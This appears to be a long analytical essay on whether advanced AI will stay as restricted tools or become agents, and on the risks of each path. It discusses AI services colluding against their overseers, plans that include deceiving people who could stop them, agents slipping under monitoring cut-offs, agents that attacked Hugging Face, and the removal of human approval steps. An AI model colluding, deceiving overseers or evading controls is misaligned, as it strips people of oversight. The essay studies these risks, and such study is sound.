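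Ngo gave his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide easily. To write it he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and general knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Designing a bridge poses some of the same difficulty. Moving one pier changes the foundations, the flow of the river, the cost and the view, and a designer who understands all four may find a compromise that no specialist would propose. Ngo accepts that an AI system could have distinct parts, but he doubts that people can specify those parts, or even understand them, without making the system much worse than one that training has organised freely.

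Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument from the history of machine learning. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah points out that systems trained as a whole had beaten carefully structured ones at vision and language. He expected collections of services to come first, since they need less computing power, and a single agent to overtake them at most tasks later. He has since described this as a moving frontier, where people need structured systems for the hardest tasks at any given time. As data and computing power grow, single systems take over those tasks, and people use structured ones for harder tasks.

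Drexler replied to Shah that broad ability consists of many different tasks. Organic chemistry and ancient Greek have few direct connections, he argued, so training one system on both should bring little benefit. Language models have weakened this argument because they learn both subjects in the same training and benefit from its breadth. Puzzle experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest one reason for this benefit, that a difficult skill can depend on simpler skills that appear only in broader data.

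Hanson thinks the critics underestimate the need for structure. He asks how "lumpy" services will be, meaning how many tasks must stay together because separating them would waste too much effort. Economists ask the same question about companies. A company tends to do work itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for, and otherwise does better to buy it from someone else. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few gigantic monopolies, but according to Hanson, most scholars now doubt that companies would grow that large even without regulation. He suspects that people who expect one giant AI agent are repeating the mistake, and he argues that systems with wider scope will need more internal structure than today's.

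The comparison overlooks that a town hires a structural engineer and an accountant separately partly because few people have time to master both professions. A general model can learn both once, and a company can then copy it as often as it likes. Cheaper models may still do the easy steps, and the work may still need many separate roles, but the systems that fill those roles don't have to be narrow.

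The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic in *Book Review* (2019), though he reached no firm conclusion. He noted that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples and seem to need common sense drawn from thousands of subjects. Drexler's answer was that a service could have such broad knowledge without being an agent. Alexander wondered whether this knowledge might be easier to produce by training agents in simulated worlds, and whether thinking eventually requires a system to choose what to read or investigate next. Language models have since acquired wide knowledge mainly by predicting text, which favours Drexler on the first doubt. But companies then used rewards to train the same models to search for information and use tools, so the second doubt looks stronger than it did in 2019.

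Ngo disagreed with Drexler mostly about the later stages of AI development. He thought it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system outperformed people at nearly everything. He also thought a superintelligent collection of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a superintelligent agent.

### When the collection acts as an agent

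A group can have effects that no member aims at. Drexler compares a collection of services to the world economy, which accumulates resources and improves its technology although nobody directs it. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant bends towards light, and says they don't amount to a will. A collection whose members compete and criticise one another doesn't have to pursue any single goal.

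The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Shah what would stop someone from connecting a few services to make an agent. Shah had described a planner that thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and an executor that carries out the next step of any plan it receives. He first suggested that the pair would have no reason to seek power, because each has a limited task. Dai replied that a plan to cure cancer might itself include deceiving people who could stop it. Shah agreed, and said that the power-seeking was now in the plan instead of the services. He still thought this was easier to deal with, partly because somebody could read the plan before the executor received it.

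In the bridge project, the approval step provides that protection. If the town sent the advisory service's first choice straight to the builders, the individual services would be the same, but together they would act on a plan that nobody had checked. A council that always accepts the first option has nearly the same effect, even with no change to the software.

Ngo expects companies to remove such steps to save time and money. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then merge the two AIs and give the combined system an open-ended aim such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats people usually discuss.

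Ngo also worries about whichever system assigns work to the others. It would need broad knowledge and would have to follow long, complex plans, so training could easily give it goals of its own. It could then use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this coordinator into smaller services as well, which again raises the question of whether divided systems can compete.

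### Collusion between services

Dividing the work also fails to protect people if the services collude, meaning that they secretly cooperate against the people they work for. For example, a critic might pass a flawed design because the designer passes the critic's work elsewhere. Collusion could do more damage if the narrow systems have complementary skills. In the bridge project, one agent can spend money, another might be able to write software, and the service that talks to officials is good at persuasion. Together they would have most of the skills needed to stay out of human control, which none of them could do alone.

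According to Drexler, AI systems can collude more easily when they are few and similar, interact repeatedly, can observe one another's actions, and can succeed even if some of them refuse to join. In 2025 he added free communication to these conditions. Developers can reverse each condition by using many different systems with opposing tasks and few channels between them, erasing each system's memory between problems, and arranging the work so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. Drexler argues that good engineering already favours most of these choices.

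Yudkowsky finds this far too optimistic. If 20 systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, he expects them to find a way to do so that their designers didn't foresee, perhaps by predicting one another's decisions without communicating. Drexler answers that such capable systems would also recognise that some of the others had opposing roles, which would make a conspiracy risky. Their disagreement depends on the earlier claim about limited goals, because a service whose only goal is to complete its current calculation has little to gain from a bargain.

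Algorithms can collude without making an agreement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. Investigators could not detect this collusion by looking for secret messages, because the algorithms sent none.

The Hugging Face attack fits Drexler's list. The agents ran on only a few models, could communicate freely through their message board, and some could carry on when others refused. The refusals show that even copies of one model don't always act together, but they weren't enough to stop the scheme. Developers who rely on restricting communication need restrictions that hold even when agents look for ways around them.

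### What language models changed

When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he thought its abstract picture of AI development still fitted, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single general model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and developers could specialise it with further training or written instructions. He had also argued that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He now conceded that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents seemed more accessible than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though services had made them less valuable.

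Tomašev and colleagues consider what happens when many agents interact. In their example, one agent plans a financial report and delegates to three others: one searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and the third analyses them. The first agent then writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. On a large enough scale, such teams could form what they call a patchwork AGI, able to do any task that people can routinely do, even though no single agent could do them all. They expect cost to encourage this, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks.

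General ability might then appear without anyone planning it. It could grow slowly as agents acquire skills, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning work. Tests of individual models wouldn't reveal it, so the paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. Such a group might hire people for physical or specialist work while the agents kept control of the objectives.

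Part of this account quickly became outdated. The paper put the limit for most models at software tasks that take under three hours, far below what METR had found by June 2026. A team member may now itself be a general agent, and the whole team may be copies of one model.

If the town gave every role in the bridge project to such copies, each with different instructions, several of Drexler's claims would still hold. People could read the messages between the copies and reject a design before construction began. The copies wouldn't have to retrain themselves on the job, and a separate development process could produce a better model.

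Drexler's claims about what each service can do fit much less well. He expected people to judge an opaque service's limits from its training and the information it received. A copy that checks steel prices may also know how to write malware, because it learned everything the general model learned. The town can withhold tools from it, but can no longer assume that a service with a narrow role has narrow abilities.

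Copies also make poor critics of one another. Suppose each of five critics misses 20% of serious design flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about 0.03% of those flaws. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, all five will miss about 10%, and adding more copies won't help.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give another reason to use different models. They argue that deep scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents with different ways of thinking than from one superintelligent agent. Their case draws on formal results and on research into organisations and science, so it still needs testing on AI teams. If they are right, the diversity that makes collusion harder would also improve the work. However, Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one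 model may coordinate more easily because their aims are more alike. A company in a hurry may care more about easy coordination than about the benefits of diversity.

Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling large groups of agents through a supervised market, separated from the open internet. Each agent would have a verified identity tied to a legal owner, and would put down a deposit that it would lose for malicious behavior. Barriers would keep agents that run code from directly calling those that hold data, and automatic cut-offs would slow or stop unusual activity. They argue that regulating visible transactions may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of a single powerful system.

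No experiment has yet tested the proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways it could fail. Agents might learn to stay just below the cut-off threshold, and anyone who captured the market's central controls could switch off the safeguards. The agents might also produce more work than people can check. The proposal includes using other AI systems to help with monitoring, but those systems would also need protection from manipulation and collusion.

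## Whether competition turns tools into agents

Ngo expected companies to remove human approval steps to save time and money. The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects much the same for restricted tools in general. The "want" in the title is figurative. Gwern thinks people have their own reasons to turn tools into agents, whereas Armstrong had argued that a tool might recommend the change itself.

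Gwern makes two arguments, and either could be right without the other. The economic argument is that a system that waits for a person is slower and therefore worth less. The argument about intelligence is that a system that chooses its own data, computations and experiments learns and reasons better. If only the economic argument is right, people who insist on tools lose speed and convenience, but if both are right, they also get worse answers.

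### The cost of waiting for a person

People usually want results, and advice is only a step towards them. In Gwern's examples, a driver who uses Google Maps would rather arrive without driving, and an investor wants money more than excellent advice about a stock. A tool leaves its user to act on the advice. The economic argument assumes that this takes time, that the user contributes less to it as the system improves, and that competitors who let the system act instead will win.

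The delay matters more as systems get faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of decisions.

The same effect occurs in office work. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to move a company's records to a new database. Each step takes a minute, and a person needs five minutes to check it.

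| Steps that a person checks | Reviewer's time | Total time | Total time if the agent were ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Every twentieth | 50 minutes | 4.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Every tenth | 1.7 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| All | 16.7 hours | 20 hours | 17 hours |

Checking every step makes the work take six times as long as leaving the agent alone. With the faster agent, it takes 51 times as long, even though the reviewer is no slower. So the pressure to remove the reviewer grows even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. The times in the table are also for a reviewer who is always available. In practice, an agent that asks a question at six in the evening may wait until morning.

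Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a check costs $5 of the reviewer's time, each step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and the reviewer catches 90% of them. Each check then prevents 0.009 mistakes on average, so it pays for itself if a mistake costs more than about $560. That makes a $10,000 payment worth checking, but not the formatting of a spreadsheet. If the agent became ten times as reliable, the break-even cost would rise to about $5,600, and the company would have reason to stop checking many steps.

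Checking every twentieth step, regardless of what the step does, catches less than 5% of the mistakes, so it is a poor compromise. If the reviewer instead checks the ten steps that could do lasting damage, the job still takes 4.2 hours, but the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes that matter most. Those steps are easier to identify in advance when they are payments than when they are lines of code.

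These sums include only what the company itself would lose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had gained nothing from leaving the agents unsupervised. Companies that weigh the cost of review only against their own losses will therefore review too little, unless the law or their contracts make them pay for harm to others.

Gwern's best evidence that human reviewers eventually stop helping comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and players picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare opening moves before the game.

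Chess suits the economic argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a blunder loses only a game. In the bridge project that illustrated Drexler's proposal, the officials' decisions also gave the services information about what the town wanted, which better software can't fully replace. The argument fails in any field where people keep catching enough serious mistakes to justify the delay they cause, or where customers will pay for human involvement.

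Competition can also give a system goals without giving it more autonomy. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what each person would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes account of how a recommendation affects later viewing. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Viewers still choose every video, so the system looks like a tool, but it now selects recommendations for their effect on the viewer. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has changed in this way, because Google probably tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. The Scientist AI's developers would have to give up this kind of selection.

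### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. The agent can act when acting would help and otherwise only report its answer, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it plans far enough ahead for the gains from experimenting to make up for the losses. Even under these assumptions, the proof doesn't show how much better the agent would be.

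The advantage can be enormous in simple cases. Suppose a plastic part fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing parts at random temperatures would take about 1,000 tests, while always testing the middle of the remaining range would take 10. In general, reducing the error to a fraction ε takes about 1/ε random tests but about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Gwern takes this result from research on active learning, in which a program selects the data it would learn most from. The gains are usually smaller in realistic experiments, though some designs that adapt as results arrive are at least 50% more efficient than dividing the tests equally.

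Some skills may be nearly impossible to learn from data that somebody else collected. A robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An agent can repeat the movements that came closest to a grip and improve on them. Similarly, programs that learn Go only from human games can struggle against strategies so bad that no human uses them, because the games contain no examples of the right reply.

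However, most of the choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A network can choose which words of a sentence to look at again and how long to work on a hard problem. Software can choose the settings for training a network, or even its design. None of these choices requires an email account or a credit card, so developers can benefit from them without giving a system more ways to affect the world.

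People can also keep control of experiments outside the computer. In the plastics example, a tool could recommend each temperature and a technician could decide whether to run the test. The laboratory would still need only 10 tests, but the technician would have to approve each one. The remaining objection is that approvals cause delay, which is part of the economic argument. Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that a tool could have a fixed set of safe, simple actions for gathering data, such as queries to Google. This kind of control wouldn't work for a skill that takes millions of physical trials to learn, unless a simulator could replace them.

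Language models have been the hardest test of the argument about intelligence. *GPT as an intelligence forklift* suggests that most of an agent's intelligence may come from a non-agent predictor, which many different agents can share. The models of 2023, which mostly imitated text, fitted that description well. Companies have since used reward to train much more capable models, but they also changed the data and computing power, so the products alone don't show how much of the improvement came from learning to act. A fairer test would give two systems the same resources, train one only to predict and the other also to act, and compare their answers to hard questions. If the predictor did as well, that would refute the strong form of Gwern's claim.

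### How Karnofsky's forecast turned out

Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His main reason was that ordinary software, nearly all of which could run as a tool, kept surpassing people in new fields. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop them, because they would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness.

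By 2016 he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he still thought it had potential. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the funder he helped to lead, he said that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also expected people to be able to inspect how an AI program reached its answers, but deep learning made that look extremely hard.

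Ben West returned to the forecast in April 2023, when chatbots were popular and agents barely worked, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West 2023). In the comments, JP Addison judged both sides fairly wrong. In his view, AI had become far more general than supporters of tools expected, yet it was "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him because he had thought such generality would require agency. Habryka disagreed, pointing out that the models predicted people, who are agents. On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, one reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was winning.

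The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a clear test of whether competition turns tools into agents. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in April 2028, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could neither take long series of actions without people nor learn as they went, and nobody had coordinated to hold agents back. By 2026, agents were already working through long tasks unattended. Whether they can learn as they go is less settled, since developers still usually freeze a model's parameters before release.

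Karnofsky was right that highly capable AI could arrive without a utility function written by its designers, and for a few years the leading products did mostly answer questions. But he was wrong about what developers would build by default. The Singularity Institute's picture of a machine with a carefully designed utility function hasn't come true either. Gwern was right that AI would move toward agents, but this supports his economic argument more than his claim that agents are more intelligent, because companies would build agents for convenience even if agents reasoned no better than tools.

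### What people let their agents do

The best data on this change come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 "agent tools" that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one for sending email, and is different from a restricted tool. All the tools in the study use the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software.

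A language model sorted the functions by whether they let an agent read, analyse or act. It also separated narrow functions, such as one for sending a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as one for controlling a web browser. Stein then estimated what people were using from download figures, which were available for 42,498 functions.

Over the 16 months, functions for acting rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and general-purpose functions rose from 41% to 50%. Software that could act accounted for 94% of general-purpose downloads. The general-purpose share of what developers published stayed at about a fifth, so its growing share of downloads came from what people chose to install.

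The increase in acting is better established than the increase in generality. Human experts agreed with 81% of the model's labels for whether a function could act, but only 72% of its labels for whether a function was general-purpose. The counts also measure installations instead of use, and may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. Software and IT work made up about 90% of downloads, so the study provides little evidence about hospitals or law firms. And because it covers only agents, it can't show how many people would have preferred a chatbot.

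People can still supervise a system that is able to act. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the 200-step example, a five-minute check after every ten steps would bring the total time to five hours. Many companies have apparently accepted such delays.

### Agents for consumers

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with agents called Dots. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026), each agent has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after its user closes the app.

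Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had started using Muse by late October. Shopping was the most common use, and people spent an average of $200 per purchase. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reported that more than a quarter of users had shopped with Muse and about a quarter used it every day. It also cited figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Muse kept 23% of its users after 14 days. That was above the 16% average for rivals including ChatGPT, but most people who tried Muse didn't stay with it.

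OpenAI first offered Dots at $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and launched them in Europe. OpenAI had said that it first needed to make Dots cheaper to run. It now sends some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots started with. It has also released GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The cost of computing was therefore part of what held agents back, and it is falling quickly.

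Both products fall between the extremes in the approval example. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* explains that Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. When a Dot starts research on its own, it can only read until a later action passes its permission checks. OpenAI also lets users write rules for their Dots and reviews some actions automatically, so software may do the checking that people did before. Both companies warn that their agents can make mistakes. Their designs focus the reviewer's time on actions where errors could do serious harm, but they protect users only as long as people read the requests before approving them.

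### What could keep people in charge

Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, but accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or stop adoption. Distrust is already an obstacle. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that people hesitate to give an agent full access to their credit cards and must also trust its decisions. He thought a few bad purchases could put many of them off. Other companies can also block agents, as Amazon did when it stopped Muse from shopping on its site.

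Airliners still have pilots in charge, decades after autopilots took over much of the flying. Gwern points out that human error causes the overwhelming majority of accidents and doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance. But accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevent. Medicine has a similar division of labour, and Stein found agent software that could process medical images but not authorise prescriptions.

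Competition hasn't led airlines to remove pilots, partly because the same rules bind every airline, so none can gain an advantage by flying without pilots. Rival armed forces aren't bound by common rules in this way. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, while operational pressure was leading those it had to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards. Even where common rules remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping a person in charge, that person might still not have time to think.

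Another reply to Gwern is that consumers choose among the products companies offer. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which warns that AI systems won't remain docile tools, says that companies are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But what makes business sense may differ from what users want. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee for purchases that Muse makes, so it has a reason to promote an agent that buys things over one that only recommends them. In a survey that Marketing Brew reports, more than 15% of consumers said they used ChatGPT to research products, but only 10% used it to buy them. Schmitt added that many people enjoy shopping. If a company sold the same model at the same price with and without the ability to act, its sales would show more clearly how many people want an agent.

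Even if most customers chose the restricted version, some would turn it into an agent themselves. A commenter on West's post observed in 2023 that people on the internet had quickly done this with language models. A company that wanted its product to remain a tool would have to keep customers from connecting it to a scaffold, which is much harder than leaving out agent features.

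## Dangers that remain when no system is an agent

If every developer kept its systems restricted and no customer connected them to a scaffold, people would be much less likely to lose control of AI. But they would still have very capable tools, which some could use to make weapons or seize power. Others might rely on the tools so heavily that they could no longer run their own affairs or notice a serious mistake.

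### A drug-discovery program that proposed poisons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published the best-known demonstration of how someone could misuse a narrow tool. A Swiss government laboratory had invited their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the team had worked on such software for decades without considering how it could be misused.

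The company's program invents molecules and scores them with models that predict how they would behave in the body. It normally favours molecules that should act against a disease and penalises those that look toxic. For the experiment, the researchers made it favour toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the models predicted would be even more toxic.

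The drug-design program did one kind of task and took no action outside the computer, and the harmful purpose came entirely from the people running it. Making it narrower would not have helped much. A program that designs drugs has to predict toxicity to avoid it, so removing that ability would also make the medicines worse.

The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the program. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that it did not show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) was sceptical of the alarm because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. A poisoner's main difficulty is probably making and handling a substance without getting caught. New designs may matter more in biology, because a pathogen can spread far beyond the people it first infects.

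### Biological tools and their safeguards

In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI examined 1,196 recent AI models that can do biological work. It found documented safeguards against misuse for 95% of the leading general language models but only 1.4% of the other models, which mostly do specialised work such as designing proteins.

That gap makes specialised models look more dangerous than they are, because most could do little to help anyone build a weapon. Epoch AI also didn't assess whether the safeguards work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 AI models on dangerous biology questions. The share of questions refused ranged from under 10% to almost all, and even the best open-weight model refused less than half.

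Universities build most of the specialised models, and they often lack the money for safeguards. Many also publish the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model, add safeguards or see how people use it. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that no legally binding rules require developers of biological models to reduce the risk of misuse.

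Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing the riskiest models before anyone trains them. This is easier for specialised models because their developers usually know what they are for, whereas a general model can develop dangerous abilities that nobody planned. A reviewer could recommend filtering the training data, limiting access to verified researchers or, as a last resort, not building the model. But researchers would often have to report their own projects for review, and Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that some might stay silent to protect their funding.

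Society can also intervene later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical substance. In February 2026, two US senators introduced a bill that would require companies selling made-to-order DNA to screen orders and verify customers, which they now do voluntarily. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), some analysts doubt that comparing orders with known dangers will be enough as design tools improve. Still, screening applies whether the customer used a restricted tool, an agent or no AI at all.

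The need for laboratory skill has been another obstacle. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a randomised trial in which language models gave beginners no statistically significant help with laboratory work. In a separate study, people with AI completed more laboratory tasks, but the study was too small for the result to be statistically significant. Other research found that AI helped substantially with biology done on a computer. So a restricted tool may bring a malicious person closer to a design but still leave them with much of the practical work to do.

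### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers sent to the National Assembly were slow to act, and within hours legislators voted to end it. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to the soldiers' reluctance.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that secretly obey them and supply them to an army. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to outdo everyone else at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons development. In each case, AI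 does what somebody in power wants, so preventing loss of control would not stop a coup.

AI soldiers would be agents, so a restricted path would block the most direct of these routes. But tools can still reduce the number of people a ruler needs. An analyst with a program that reads every message in a country could replace thousands of informers. Having to involve many people protects against plots, because any one of them could expose the plan. If each member had an independent 5% chance of doing so, a plot of 200 people would have less than one chance in 28,000 of staying secret, while a plot of ten would have about a 60% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another.

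Even an honest predictor without goals could help a president cancel an election. The president could ask which generals would refuse to cooperate, then dismiss them beforehand. A guardrail like the Scientist AI's might block the answer, but only if the people in charge of it had listed this kind of harm. A president who controlled the system could also remove the guardrail.

### Losing influence without a coup

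People could also lose control of society without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people both because people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work. This dependence may matter more. A state funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers educated and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to do so if it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits.

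In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Workers would then earn less, so the economy would produce less of what they want. AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to protect their position by voting. Young people would also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the shift to AI.

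Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say, and an extreme one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems safe would not be enough to prevent them.

A restricted path should slow this process, since people would still have to use the tools and decide what to do with the results. But the process depends on how much human work AI replaces, which is only loosely related to whether the AI is an agent. If a translation tool lets one person do the work of ten, the other nine may lose their jobs even though the tool never acts on its own.

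In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson illustrate the difference with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. The "Automator" watches through a camera on a worker's helmet and gives directions that an untrained person can follow. The "Assistant" suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and creates practice cases for the mechanic to learn from. A person does the physical work in both cases, so both could count as restricted tools. But the Automator would make a mechanic's training almost worthless, whereas the Assistant would let mechanics do more with their training.

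Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that only technologies that create new tasks requiring human expertise are certain to help workers. The economist Joshua Gans objects that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. If the Assistant allowed many more people to become good mechanics, passengers might benefit while mechanics' pay fell. That would weaken the case that such tools protect wages, but the tools might still protect human influence, because airlines would still depend on people who understood the aircraft.

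Companies may not build many tools like the Assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026), Acemoglu thinks technology companies build automation because they expect businesses to want it, and businesses plan for automation because they expect to find nothing else on the market. A rule against agents wouldn't change those expectations, since companies could comply by selling the Automator.

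In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would drift into powerlessness so smoothly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow or reverse it. People who expected to lose their jobs or their say in politics would organise, and serious conflict might come before AI had replaced most of them.

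People would probably resist, so gradual disempowerment is far from inevitable. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a government fears unrest partly because it needs people to work and to keep order. Resistance would therefore have the best chance while AI still depended on people, and a restricted path could make that period longer.

### Advice that nobody can check

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm, and he was right. Had he trusted the warning, it might have led to a nuclear war, even though the system could do nothing but display it.

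People find it harder to doubt a system that is usually right. Suppose a maintenance tool gives wrong advice in 20 of 1,000 inspections, and an alert mechanic catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving four. A better version makes only five mistakes, but the mechanic now trusts it and catches just 20% of them. Four mistakes still get through, so the better tool lets the mechanic pay less attention but makes the inspections no more reliable.

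Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that assists an expert doesn't have to be nearly perfect. A stethoscope that sometimes misses a disease is still useful to a doctor who can judge what it reveals. An untrained person following the Automator's directions couldn't judge them, and if airlines stopped training mechanics, eventually nobody could.

A tool can help by showing the reasons for its answers. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that people need a tool that picks out the best research, presents it accurately and lets them question it. But people need some knowledge from outside the tool to question its answers. And if many governments or banks relied on the same model, one error could affect them all at once.

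There is little direct evidence of how often over-trust in AI would lead to a disaster. A restricted tool at least gives somebody a chance to stop and think, which an agent acting alone doesn't. Organisations would benefit from that chance only if they kept people who could do the work without the tool and gave them enough time to disagree with its output.

### Should an AI system be able to refuse?

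A human chemist asked to invent poisons might have resigned, but the drug-discovery program would propose whatever its users told it to favour. A well-aligned general agent could refuse such a request, and could also refuse to help a president cancel an election. If AI systems replace people whose consciences once limited those in power, their complete obedience is itself a risk.

Some of the agents at Hugging Face refused to join the attack, so refusal of this kind is already possible. But developers can't yet give an agent good values reliably, and an agent willing to override its owner for a bad reason could be much more dangerous than an obedient tool. A compromise would be an agent that may decline to help but never resists people who want to switch it off or retrain it. This would protect against a customer with a harmful request, but would offer little protection against a government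 or company that could retrain the agent until it obeyed.

Outside safeguards can give a tool some of the protection that an agent's refusals provide. Nearly all the leading language models with safeguards in Epoch AI's study rely partly on filters that check requests or answers. A company could put a similar filter around a predictor without goals. But whoever runs the system can remove the filter, just as whoever trains an agent can remove its tendency to refuse.

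The strongest objection to the case for agents that can refuse harmful requests is that agents also supply skilled labour. Researchers used to distinguish between chatbots, which gave beginners knowledge, and specialised biological tools, which helped experts. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black observe in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents are blurring this distinction because they can operate the specialised tools themselves. NTI also found that agents had made such tools easier to use, though safeguards often blocked legitimate work too.

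Agents can do some laboratory work as well. In one project that NTI describes, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory. Such laboratories can still perform only particular procedures and are less flexible than a human researcher. If that changed, a malicious person with an agent would need much less skill and fewer accomplices, while one with a restricted tool would still have to find people to do the work.

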